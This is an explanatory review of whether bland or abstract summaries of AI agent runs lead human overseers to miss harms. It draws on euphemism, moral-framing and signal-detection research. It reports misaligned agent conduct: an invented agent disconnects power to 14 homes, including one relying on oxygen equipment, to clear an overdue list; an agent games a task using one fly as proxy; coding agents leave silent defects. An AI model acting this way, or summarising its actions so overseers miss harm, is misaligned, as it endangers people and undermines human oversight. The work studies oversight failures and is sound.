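# Do neutral summaries of AI agents' actions make human reviewers miss harm?

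## Agent records, summaries and what it means to miss a harm

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A person sets the goal, and the agent decides which files to open, which commands to run and when the work is finished. Agents now write software, analyse data and handle email, purchases and customer accounts. Because they can delete files and spend money, the organisations that deploy them usually want someone to be able to review an agent's actions and object to them.

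In practice, the human reviewer mostly reads a summary. A summary is shorter than the full record of the agent's run, uses more general terms, and often has a neutral, businesslike tone. Reviewers might therefore miss a harm they would have flagged in the full record, or judge it to be milder than it was. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from people who were reading about something other than AI agents.

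### What a trajectory contains, and who reads it

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. It treats "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms for transcript. Here, *trajectory* means the full record, and *trace* means the part that an interface shows to a person, roughly as *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses the word. Anthropic also separates the record from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Even a complete trajectory is a record of commands and responses, so a reader still has to work out what effects they had.

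Few people read trajectories from end to end, because they are long. In a small example from *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), researchers asked a system of five cooperating agents a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages to reach an answer of two city names, and the raw log was 7,230 words long. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, describes running nine models ten times each on 71 cybersecurity tasks. This produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them over 10,000 words. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a single run in which an agent did a machine-learning project and wrote the paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), 89% of them in work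 that the main agent had delegated to sub-agents. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours to read them all.

Agent records are hard to review because they are long and because the evidence for one decision may be spread across a message, a tool result and an intermediate file that are far apart in the record, as Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that when several agents are at work, no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning, even if each log is readable by itself.

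The record of an agent's work sometimes reveals a fault that can't be seen in its output. Passi and Singh watched a biology laboratory test agents on an easy task, calculating the average walking speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. One agent passed because its figures fell within tolerance. When the team reviewed how the agent had worked, they found that it had used one fly as a proxy for all the others, and that fly happened to walk at close to the average speed.

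So people read something shorter. Users, for example, approve an agent's steps as it works, then look over what it produced. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Practitioners based their understanding of an agent on what they could see, such as outputs, file changes and logs, and were much less sure about what it did out of view. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which the stream of requests wears users down and they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

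Another group, safety staff at AI companies, may have to look for misuse across many sessions at once. Anthropic's two-stage summaries, discussed below, are one response. Outside evaluators like the UK institute increasingly have language models label and condense transcripts for them. Pilditch and colleagues built their tool, Transect, so that each label links back to the passage behind it. They worry that an evaluator who cannot check a model's labels has only replaced unread transcripts with claims that nobody can verify. NIST, the US standards agency, has contributed to a joint paper with the UK institute on how to build and validate such tools.

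### The power cut: omission, abstraction and relabeling

Take an invented case. An electricity utility tells an agent to clear its overdue accounts. The agent finds 14 households that are more than 60 days behind. Disconnecting a customer takes the account off the overdue list, so the agent cuts the power to all 14 by remote command. One of the homes carries a flag, because somebody there relies on home oxygen equipment that runs on mains electricity. The trajectory contains lines like these:

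```
09:14:02  READ   accounts, overdue > 60 days          -> 14 found
09:14:31  READ   account 0417, 12 Alder Court, owes $212.40
                 FLAG: home oxygen equipment at this address
09:14:36  PLAN   disconnecting removes account from overdue list
09:14:40  WRITE  meter 0417, remote disconnect        -> power off
          (13 further disconnections)
09:16:12  CHECK  accounts, overdue > 60 days          -> 0 found
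```

An abstract summary of this run is "14 account status changes processed", and a relabeled one is "service adjustments completed". Neither is false, and a supervisor with forty summaries to review in a morning might approve both.

A summary can change what a trajectory records in three ways. *Omission* leaves out the fact that made the action harmful. *Abstraction* replaces particular people, objects and effects with a general category. *Relabeling* keeps the fact but gives it a milder or more official name. The two summaries above mix these changes, as real ones tend to. Both omit the oxygen equipment, in addition to any other changes in wording. The differences are easier to see when only one thing changes at a time.

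| Change | Summary of the power cut | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cut power to 14 homes with overdue bills, one flagged for home oxygen equipment | Nothing needed to see the harm |
| Omission | Cut power to 14 homes with overdue bills | The fact that made one cut dangerous to life |
| Abstraction | Changed the status of 14 overdue accounts, one with a medical flag | The homes, the electricity and the oxygen |
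| Relabeling | Completed service adjustments at 14 homes with overdue bills, one flagged for home oxygen equipment | The plain name of the act |

A careful reader who knows how utilities talk can recognize "service adjustment" as a relabeling of "disconnection", especially beside the words "overdue bills". If the summary omits the disconnection, the reader can discover it only by opening the trajectory. Abstraction falls somewhere between these cases. "Changed the status" could mean cutting off a customer's power or moving the customer to a payment plan, so the reader has reason to ask which happened but can't tell from the summary. Abstraction and relabeling also overlap, since "service adjustment" is both a euphemism and a broad category. This overlap will matter for the experiments on euphemism discussed later.

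Summaries can also describe things that never happened. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) used a model to summarise the runs of agents that operate a computer, and had people check the summaries. Checkers had to compare each reported action with the screenshots, because the summariser might have made it up. A summary's wording can also alarm or reassure a reader, and checkers were told to ignore words like "malicious" and "harmful" at that stage and verify only the actions.

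### Not noticing, and noticing but shrugging

Suppose two supervisors both raised no objection to the power cut. The first read "14 account status changes processed", assumed these were database updates, and didn't realize that anyone had lost power. The second read "service adjustments completed" and understood that this meant disconnections, but thought of them as routine debt collection. This supervisor rated them perhaps 3 out of 10 for seriousness, but would have rated them 8 after reading the bare log.

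The first supervisor failed to notice a harm because it had too little *moral salience*, meaning how readily a reader notices that an action wrongs or injures someone. The second noticed it but rated it as mild. She needed the missing details, whereas he had enough information and might have reacted to a blunter verb. A yes-or-no question about whether to flag the run cannot distinguish these two failures, because both supervisors answer no. Researchers have to ask what the reader thinks happened as well as how bad it was.

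Reviewers can fail to notice a problem at several stages. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes left silent defects, in code that passed the study's hidden checks and so gave no sign of failure. Participants were often highly confident while missing these defects. Some ran only generic checks, others never produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, and some misread evidence they had. They readily found failures that were visible. The result applies only in part to moral harms, because a person who overlooks a bug might still react at once to a cut-off oxygen supply.

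### Hit rates, false alarms and what they separate

Judging a summary requires counting both the harms its readers miss and the harmless actions they flag, because a reader who flags everything misses no harms but is no help in finding them. Psychologists measure both kinds of error using signal detection theory, a way of analysing judgements made on uncertain evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who have to catch inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

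It starts from two proportions. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of harmful cases that a reviewer flags. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of harmless cases that the same reviewer flags. Now imagine that each case arouses some amount of suspicion, that harmful cases arouse more on average, and that both kinds vary around their average in the same bell-shaped way. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, so it measures how well the reviewer tells harmful from harmless cases. The *criterion*, written c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them, so it measures how much suspicion the reviewer needs before flagging. The formulas are

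d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A d′ of zero means guessing. A positive c means a reviewer who leans toward letting things pass.

The following figures are invented. They show how two summaries can produce the same number of misses for different reasons.

| What reviewers read | H | F | d′ | c |
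|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Summary A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Summary B | 0.60 | 0.03 | 2.13 | 0.81 |

With either summary, reviewers catch 60% of the harmful runs, down from 80%. With summary A, they raise as many false alarms as before, so d′ falls because the summary has lost information that separated harmful from harmless runs. The criterion also rises, to 0.51, but only because the midpoint between the harmful and harmless distributions has moved. The reviewers' threshold relative to the harmless runs hasn't changed. With summary B, reviewers distinguish harmful from harmless runs as well as before but are more reluctant to flag them.

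If readers of summary B were told to be more suspicious, until they again flagged 10% of harmless runs, their hit rate would return to about 0.80. Getting readers of summary A back to 0.80 the same way would mean accepting false alarms on about 24% of harmless runs. False alarms add up when harm is rare. Among 1,000 runs, 10 of them harmful, readers of the full record would catch 8 of the harmful runs and raise 99 false alarms, while readers of summary B would catch 6 and raise about 30. An overworked safety team might prefer the summary B result.

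A reasonable first guess is that, of the three kinds of change, omission lowers d′ and relabeling raises c. But relabeling can also lower d′ if it removes information. For example, if a utility's agent uses "service adjustment" both for cutting people off and for reconnecting them, a reviewer can't tell from the label which one happened.

A study needs enough harmful and harmless cases for these measures to work. When a reviewer flags every harmful case, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 0.95. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people told AI teammates from human ones, applies this correction to both rates.

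A hit rate on its own can mislead. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) tested judge models, language models that decide whether an agent's work is harmful or correct, as they vetted an agent's actions before execution. As the window the main judge had to check grew from length one to length eight, its hit rate rose from 0.765 to 0.970, but its false rejection rate on clean work rose from 0.419 to 0.935. By the formula above, d′ fell from about 0.93 to 0.37. These judges were models, and people may not respond to longer windows in the same way, but a hit rate on its own can mislead for human reviewers too.

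In an internal Anthropic study with 1,053 testers, those who had to approve everything missed 86.4% of threats, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The post doesn't give their false-alarm rate either, so the 86.4% could mean that they couldn't recognise threats or that they had stopped looking.

### Whether anyone has run the direct test

The ideal test would show people the same agent runs, both harmful and harmless, in a concrete version and a neutral version with the same facts. It would compare hit rates, false-alarm rates and severity ratings. It would also need a group that sees the full trajectory, since without a summary, reviewers often have a record that nobody reads to the end. A shorter view may work better than the raw material. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, eight models that looked for consequential decisions by software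 agents mostly did better with an organised view of the evidence than with the original context.

Eight searches, seven of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web, found no such experiment on people. They did not cover PubMed, the index of medical and some psychological research, so an experiment could be indexed there. A gap would not be surprising, since *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of developers, criticizes most work on overseeing AI for being either conceptual or confined to artificial checking tasks.

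Several studies come close to testing whether neutral summaries make reviewers miss harm. Microsoft's studies of people checking an agent's work, covered in their own section below, compare ways of presenting a run but test for plain errors. *AgentGUI* (2026) measured comprehension by having eight people answer questions about agent trajectories in two interfaces. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments, using signal detection measures, in which the design of the information shown to people changed how well they caught an AI's mistakes. However, those people were validating information that an AI had extracted, which is very different from judging whether somebody was hurt.

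Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studies something closer to harm. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants judged each action as it came. Others first set standing rules for broad categories such as "delete something" or "spend money", and this second group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that got through individually, rather than through an automatic rule. But Yan compared whole permission systems and did not vary the wording of the actions, so the study cannot show how blander descriptions would have affected people's decisions.

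Results from the browser game behind the scalex.dev post suggest that bland names may lead reviewers to miss harm. Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock, in 409,000 recorded decisions, and missed a third of the threats on average. The command they missed most was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. Its text appeared in the log just above the prompt, but 64.7% of players approved the command. The miss rate across the three threats of this type was 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code. This is close to relabeling, because the command had a familiar name that didn't describe the harm. But this was a game in which about a third of the commands were threats, and the commands differed in more than their names.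 To see the danger in "npm run analyze", players had to read and understand a second text.

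## Experiments that replace a plain word with a softer one

Psychologists have made cleaner comparisons than the browser game allows by describing the same act to two groups of people and giving each group a different name for it. The participants judged people and companies, not AI agents. But their judgements were moral, so in that respect these experiments are closer to the power cut than studies of people looking for bugs are.

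The idea behind these experiments comes from Albert Bandura, a psychologist who studied how people do harm without feeling guilty, which he called moral disengagement. One way they do this is euphemistic labeling, or describing harmful conduct in sanitized language until it seems respectable. Bandura's theory is about wrongdoers excusing their own acts, as the subtitle of his 2016 book, *How People Do Harm and Live with Themselves*, suggests, whereas an agent's supervisor is judging what the agent did.

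*Working the System*, an essay from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped that cites Bandura, argues that phrases such as "side door" helped two wealthy parents in the US college admissions scandal live with themselves but don't fool objective third parties. Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015) studied hints, such as a motorist asking a police officer whether they could skip the paperwork. Participants thought an unethical act was more permissible, and more likely to happen, when the speaker only hinted at it. How permissible the act seemed explained more of its perceived likelihood when people judged their own acts than when they judged other people's.

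If wrongdoers were the only people taken in by euphemisms, reviewers would have little to worry about. The experiments on onlookers suggest otherwise.

### Agreeable and disagreeable names

Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the narrative*, ran four studies with 1,906 US residents. They wrote short statements about fictional people and changed a single term between versions. In one statement, Emily worked at either "a meat processing plant" or "a slaughterhouse". Other statements replaced "killing" with "neutralizing" and "torture" with "enhanced interrogation".

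The studies in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) used different ratings. In Studies 1 and 2, participants rated how much they agreed with the action, how true and how deceptive the statement was, and whether it was, strictly speaking, a lie. In Study 3, they rated the speaker's trustworthiness and moral character, and how much criticism the speaker deserved. In Study 4, participants rated only their agreement with the action, and some also received factual details of the event.

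People judged an act more favorably when it had an agreeable name. The details in Study 4 reduced this effect but did not remove it. Details could reduce the effect by telling people what they would otherwise have to guess from a vague term. A soldier who "neutralized" someone may have captured him, and a reader who learns that the man died no longer has to guess. But if guessing explained the whole effect, enough detail would have made the two names equivalent. Some of the effect may come from the feeling a word evokes, or from participants who read the name and skimmed the details. Kara-Yakoubian notes that nobody yet knows which property of a euphemism causes the effect.

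This is the most useful result here for anyone who designs summaries. "Service adjustments completed" gives a supervisor almost nothing except the label. Study 4 suggests that the same label would matter less if the summary also mentioned the overdue bills and the home oxygen equipment, because the supervisor would have facts to judge it against. Summarising consists largely of removing such facts, so reviewers tend to see labels when labels influence them most.

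Walker and colleagues report that participants also judged both wordings to be largely truthful and distinct from lies. Suspicion would send a reviewer back to the agent's trajectory, but a soft word that seems true gives no cause for it. Participants also rated people who described a well-known action in agreeable terms as considerably more moral and trustworthy than liars. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who later finds out what "service adjustment" meant might go on trusting the summariser.

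Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), three members of the team, found the pattern again with political language. In *Partisan language in a polarized world*, they recruited 1,121 Democrats and Republicans and described events in liberal terms ("expand voting rights"), conservative terms ("reduce election security") or neutral ones ("expand mail-in voting"). Partisan wording pushed the two parties' opinions further apart, and according to PsyPost's *More biased, more trustworthy*, extra detail again weakened the effect without removing it. Walker's doctoral thesis, *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (2023), brings together both lines of work and reports eight experiments with 4,828 participants. This is a respectable body of evidence, but it comes from one research group using much the same materials, so another group still needs to replicate it.

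In the political experiments, neutral descriptions were the best way to win trust from both parties at once, and both accepted them as accurate. Participants had a full factual account in front of them when they judged trustworthiness, which a reviewer with only the summary would not have. Still, people seem ready to take a neutral tone as a sign of a fair account.

### Translating the euphemism back

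Stanley and Neck (2025) tested how onlookers judge bribery and fraud in *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments*, with 3,081 participants across their studies. Some participants read a euphemism for the offence and others read the plain term. Those who read the euphemism judged the offence less severe, which in turn made them less motivated to punish the offender. This is closer to noticing a harm and taking it less seriously than to missing it.

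Stanley and Neck then tried to undo the effect by openly translating the euphemism back into its plain form. This moved judgements of severity and punishment only part of the way toward those of people who had read the plain label from the start. Walker and colleagues had instead added facts about the event, which also left part of the effect in place. So a glossary on a reviewer's dashboard explaining that "service adjustment" includes disconnection would probably help less than writing "disconnection" in the summary. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in a review of research on linguistic framing, are more hopeful because people can always reframe an issue for themselves, but Stanley and Neck's participants had help with the reframing and it only partly worked.

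### Six things a company might do

The best source for the size of the effect is a French experiment reported in *‘Let’s call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’* (Farrow, Grolleau and Mzoughi, 2021). The researchers recruited 680 people through the online work platform Foule Factory. Half read six descriptions of bad corporate conduct and half read six of good conduct. Within each half, 170 people saw plain wording and 170 saw euphemisms. Participants rated each act from 1 (very unethical) to 7 (very ethical) and said whether they would sign a petition about it. The table gives the results for bad conduct, with the paper's own English wording.

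| Plain wording | Softer wording | Mean rating, plain → softer | Would sign against it, plain → softer |
|---|---|---|---|
| polluted the river | discharged effluents in the river | 1.18 → 1.08 | 84% → 84% |
| spread sewage sludge | spread biosolids | 2.35 → 3.18 | 48% → 35% |
| fired several employees | invited several collaborators to continue their career in more promising sectors | 3.52 → 4.71 | 11% → 6% |
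| paid a bribe | paid a soft commission | 1.56 → 2.00 | 53% → 50% |
| supplier employs young children | supplier hires young employees under the legal working age | 1.18 → 1.76 | 80% → 65% |
| used strategic moral harassment | had to highly increase several professional constraints | 1.11 → 3.00 | 81% → 28% |

The softer wording raised the ratings of five acts out of six. The harassment result stands out, but the two descriptions differed by far more than a label. In the plain version, the company harassed employees so that they would resign and it could avoid paying them compensation. In the softer one, it "had to" increase professional constraints, and several employees left voluntarily. Besides relabeling the harassment, the softer version describes it more abstractly and omits the company's aims of driving people out and saving money. The drop from 81% to 28% is therefore weak evidence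 about the effect of relabeling alone.

The bribery pair is a much better test because both versions state that the company paid €200,000 to the public officials in charge of awarding a €5 million contract, and only the name of the payment differs. With the softer name, the rating rose by 0.44 points, and the share willing to sign fell by three percentage points, a drop that could easily be chance. In the river pair, readers could still see that something had gone into the water, and the softer wording made the act look slightly worse. Both results fit Walker and colleagues' finding that a label matters less to readers who have the facts.

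The child labour example fits less well, because the softer description still included the fact that the workers were under age and even made the illegality explicit, yet support for a petition fell from 80% to 65%. Calling them "young employees" rather than "young children" apparently reduced support more than mentioning the law increased it. The "biosolids" example is also hard to interpret, since some participants may not have known that the word means treated sewage. Farrow and colleagues tried to choose pairs that overlapped heavily in meaning, but they acknowledge that a euphemism and its plain counterpart often overlap only in part.

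Flagging an action in an oversight system is a decision, so willingness to sign the petition is a better guide to it than the ratings. Averaged over the six acts, willingness to sign fell from about 60% to 45%. Without the harassment case, it fell from 55% to 48%. A larger change in the rating did not always come with a larger drop in willingness to sign. Softening "fired" raised the rating by 1.19 points, past the midpoint of the scale, but few people were willing to sign a petition about layoffs even with the plain wording. Softening "young children" changed the rating half as much but reduced willingness to sign by three times as many percentage points. Milder wording changes what people do only if they were close to their threshold for acting.

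Farrow and colleagues expected euphemisms not to work on people who considered companies hypocritical, but they found no sign of this for the six bad acts. If this carries over to AI agents, a supervisor with a generally low opinion of them would be no less susceptible to a soft summary.

The descriptions of good conduct provide a rough check on whether readers could still tell good from bad. Flattering language raised the average rating of good acts from 5.97 to 6.42, while softer language raised that of bad acts from 1.82 to 2.62. The gap between them shrank only from 4.15 points to 3.80. In signal-detection terms, that looks more like a shift toward a lenient criterion than a loss of sensitivity. A neutral summary of an agent's run would instead make the good acts sound duller too, so the ratings of good and bad acts might end up closer together than they did here.

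### Whether the soft word soothes or the harsh word alarms

The closest thing to an outside replication of the torture example is a set of five experiments that Kimberly Rios and Dominik Mischkowski ran before Walker's paper, comparing the terms "torture" and "enhanced interrogation" (summarised in Ohio University, 2019). In the first, 293 people read an article describing the same treatment of terrorism suspects under one of two headlines. People who read the "torture" version were less supportive of the treatment and more willing to sign a petition to make it less severe. The next two experiments, with 297 and 316 people, also asked readers to rate the treatment's severity and their own distress, and both ratings were higher with "torture". These three experiments took place in the weeks after a US Senate committee's report on the CIA's interrogations, when the subject was receiving heavy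 news coverage. Two years later, Rios and Mischkowski found the effect again in a nationally representative sample of 1,050 people. Both liberals and conservatives showed the effect.

The fifth experiment, with 1,223 people, tried four labels. "Interrogation" and "harsh interrogation" had much the same effect as "enhanced interrogation". It seems that the word "torture" alarmed people, and that "enhanced" did little to calm them. A summariser can therefore produce a milder reaction with an ordinary, businesslike noun, without a clever euphemism.

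The same result is a reason to expect smaller effects in agent oversight. "Torture", "bribe" and "harassment" express condemnation of the act as well as naming it, and agent logs seldom contain words like that. The record of the power cut uses "remote disconnect" and "power off", which are already fairly bland. Replacing them with "service adjustment" removes information but very little condemnation. An experiment that compares "torture" with "enhanced interrogation" will therefore probably overstate the effect of a summariser replacing one technical phrase with another.

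A softer word can also make readers judge more harshly. Farrow and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Gernsbacher and others, in which readers viewed people more negatively when a description said they had "special needs" than when it said they had a disability. A euphemism can pick up the associations of the word it replaces. A reviewer who sees "service adjustment" every day, and has opened a few of the records behind it, might come to treat the phrase as a warning.

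Grammar can soften an account even if every noun stays the same. In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) found that US television news used constructions that hide who did what, such as the passive voice and verbs turned into nouns, more often for killings by police than for killings by civilians. In an online experiment, people who read such language were less likely to hold the officer morally responsible or to demand penalties, especially when the victim was unarmed. "14 account status changes processed" uses both constructions, so a supervisor can't tell from it whether the agent, the billing software or a colleague made the decision.

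### From rating an act to finding one

All these experiments showed participants the act and asked them a question about it. In the French experiment, each person judged either six bad acts or six good ones, so nobody had to pick out a harmful act from among harmless ones. Farrow and colleagues' petition figures resemble a hit rate, but they have no matching false-alarm rate. A safety reviewer, by contrast, may read hundreds of harmless runs before reaching the power cut, and nobody points out that line and asks her how ethical the act was.

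The effect on detection could be larger than these ratings suggest. Farrow and colleagues describe a theory by Kreps and Monin (2011) that people carry mental templates of typical ethical violations, and start to think in moral terms only when something resembles one. "Facilitating payment" may not match a template the way "bribe" does. In the experiments, the rating scale prompted participants to think about ethics. A busy reviewer gets no such prompt, and may think about ethics only if the wording brings it to mind. Wording can also change what people believe happened. In an experiment by Loftus and Palmer (1974), people's estimates of how fast cars had been going depended on whether the question used a verb like "hit" or "smashed".

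The effect could also be smaller for reviewers of agents, because they know they are looking for harm and can learn a summariser's vocabulary. Walker notes as a limitation that participants had no information about the speaker, whereas a reviewer reads the same tool's output every day and can often open the record behind it.

One experiment, an economic game, measured something like a false-alarm rate. In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, players chose whether to cooperate with a partner and could then pay to punish that partner. Some chose between buttons marked "I cooperate" and "I cheat", others between "A" and "B". Players who saw the neutral letters punished cheating less often, but antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of a partner who cooperated, was the same in both groups. If punishing a cheat counts as a hit and punishing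 a cooperator as a false alarm, the neutral labels reduced hits without reducing false alarms, which is a loss of sensitivity. But the players were reacting to their own partners, with their own money at stake, and "I cheat" is an extremely blunt label.

There is little evidence on professionals. The French participants were online workers, and Walker and colleagues recruited US residents rather than trained reviewers. Farrow and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Suslava of company earnings calls, in which managers' euphemisms for poor results misled investors, and share returns were lower afterwards. Many investors read such calls for a living and have money at stake, so expertise evidently doesn't fully protect people from being misled. The study used market data, though, and managers may use euphemisms when the outlook is worse in ways the figures don't yet show. The news was also financial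 and involved no victim.

Delegation also complicates the comparison, because a user who approves an agent's work is often the person who assigned it, and so is partly judging their own decision. Bandura's theory, and Chakroff and colleagues' result about one's own acts, may apply more to that user than to an outside auditor. Rittenburg, Gladney and Stephenson (2016), in *The Effects of Euphemism Usage in Business Contexts*, found that people rated business actions described in euphemisms as more appropriate, and were more likely to say they would take those actions themselves. Managerial oversight made no significant difference to how appropriate people rated the actions, but it did affect whether they said they would take them.

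The real case that most resembles a supervisor reading a summary is the sexual abuse scandal at Penn State, a US university. Lucas and Fyke (2014), as described by Farrow and colleagues, concluded that euphemistic language damaged ethical decisions there, partly by affecting how visible the acts were. When someone reports wrongdoing to a superior in soft terms, the superior can misread the report in the wrongdoer's favour. A case study can't separate the effect of the words from the motives of the people using them, and those motives may have been strong in an institution with a reputation to protect. Participants in the experiments had nothing to gain from a milder reading, whereas a manager whose agent has just cleared the overdue accounts has a reason to prefer one.

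## Experiments that compare abstract with concrete descriptions

Summaries not only rename things but also describe them more generally, so that the home at 12 Alder Court becomes an account, and cutting off its electricity becomes a change of status. Psychologists have used moral dilemmas, charity appeals and mock trials to test versions of the common intuition that an act seems less wrong when it is described in general terms. Several of the best-known results shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments.

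### When distance was supposed to make people harsher

According to *construal level theory*, an influential theory in social psychology, people think about distant things in more abstract terms. An event can be distant because it is far away or far off in time, because it happens to somebody else, or because it is unlikely. For example, people think of a holiday next year as a rest from work, but the day before they leave, they think about their passport and the taxi to the airport.

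In *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008) applied the theory to morality and reached a conclusion that goes against the worry that summaries make reviewers miss harm. They reasoned that moral principles are abstract and excuses are concrete, so people who think about an act from a distance should apply the principle and give less weight to the excuse. Participants judged acts such as a family eating its dead dog more severely when they imagined the acts further in the future or from another person's point of view. Good acts, such as adopting a disabled child, also seemed more virtuous when they were more distant in time.

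This result suggests that a reviewer would judge an agent's actions more harshly if a neutral summary put distance between her and them. But the details in these stories were meant to excuse the act. In one, a brother and sister have sex, but they use contraception and agree to do it only once. Without those details, only "incest" remains. In the power cut, the details make the act worse, and an abstract account hides the oxygen equipment.

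Agent logs contain details that make an action look worse and details that make it look better. "Deleted 3,000 customer files" sounds alarming until the log shows that the files were duplicates and the agent had backed them up. So even if Eyal and colleagues were right about how people judge the stories in their experiments, the effect of an abstract summary would depend on which details it left out.

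### "How" questions and "why" questions

Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, set out to build on this work and got the opposite result. They tried to change how abstractly people were thinking without making the acts seem nearer or farther away. In their first study, 34 students at Northwestern University wrote about improving their health. Half explained why they would do it, then why that reason mattered, and so on toward increasingly general purposes. The other half explained how they would do it, in increasingly specific steps. Everyone then judged the same four acts, including the dog, the siblings and a student cheating in an exam. On a scale where 5 was the harshest rating, the "how" group averaged 3.67 and the "why" group 2.55.

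Their next three studies had similar results. In one, 46 students judged wrongs closer to college life, such as leaving a friend in danger of alcohol poisoning. The "how" group was again harsher. When students retold the stories from memory, that group also used more concrete language, which is some evidence that the exercise had worked. In another, students who had listed particular kinds of dogs, birds and fish were harsher than students who had named the broader categories those animals belong to. Concrete thinkers also gave more credit for good acts, so they weren't simply in a more critical mood.

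In *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, Žeželj and Jokić (2014) then repeated four of the two teams' experiments with psychology students in Belgrade. They used the original materials and combined their data with those of the other laboratories. The table gives the number of participants in brackets.

| What differed between groups | Original finding | Belgrade | Laboratories combined |
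|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong act happens tomorrow or next year | Harsher for next year | No difference (116) | No difference (210) |
| Wrong act seen from one's own or another's viewpoint | Harsher from another's | Same as original (105) | Same as original (145) |
| Good act happens tomorrow or next year | More virtuous next year | No difference (84) | No difference (131) |
| "How" or "why" questions beforehand | Harsher after "how" | Same as original (48) | Same as original (163) |

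The effect of time disappeared. Gong and Medin had also repeated that experiment, with 36 students, and reported that the students judged distant acts more mildly. The averages printed in their paper show the reverse, but they are probably in the wrong order, because Žeželj and Jokić, who had the data, also describe the American result as the opposite of the Israeli one.

The effect of viewpoint held up, with people judging an act about 0.6 standard deviations less harshly when they imagined it from their own point of view. This may be relevant to users who review work they delegated, although the participants were judging acts such as breaking a promise to a dying parent.

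The "how" effect was smaller, at about a third of a standard deviation in the combined data. Gong and Medin, in *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)*, call it fairly robust because three research groups in three countries had found it. The result from one of these, Eyal's own group, fell just short of statistical significance.

In the same exchange, Eyal, Liberman and Trope interpreted it differently. They asked 83 students to consider either how or why the person in each story had acted, or gave them no instruction. Students who considered why thought more about the circumstances and less about the moral principle. "Why" questions may therefore have led people to look for excuses, in which case the milder judgements had little to do with abstract thinking. On a scale from −5 (very wrong) to 5 (completely OK), the "how" group averaged −3.54, the "why" group −2.67 and the group without instructions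 −2.81. If either instruction changed people's usual judgement, it was the instruction to consider how the person had acted.

A trajectory contains an agent's reasons as well as its actions, so a summary can emphasize either. A reader might look for excuses after reading "Cleared the overdue list to meet the target" but not after reading "sent a disconnect command to 14 meters". This is a guess based on students' opinions about incest and flags, but it would be easy to test.

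### Whether distance makes people think abstractly at all

The moral experiments assume that psychological distance makes thinking more abstract. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested this assumption in 78 laboratories with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between two descriptions of ordinary actions. For locking a door, the concrete description was "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one was "securing the house". According to the theory, people who imagine doing these things next year should choose the abstract description more often than people who imagine doing them tomorrow.

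Distance in time, place and likelihood barely affected how abstract a description people chose. The effect of time was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study from 1998. The effect of place was 0.04, compared with 0.55 in the original, and the effect of likelihood was 0.03. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted. People chose more abstract descriptions for somebody similar to themselves than for somebody different, by 0.27 standard deviations.

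That reversal probably occurred because participants chose kinder descriptions for people like themselves, which may matter more for summaries than the main result does. A peer reviewer had suggested that the abstract descriptions also sounded nicer, so Calderon and colleagues asked about 600 other people to rate the descriptions. These raters found the abstract ones more positive, by 0.67 standard deviations when they rated each description alone and by 0.75 when they compared the pairs. When the researchers accounted for this difference, the effect of social distance fell to almost zero.

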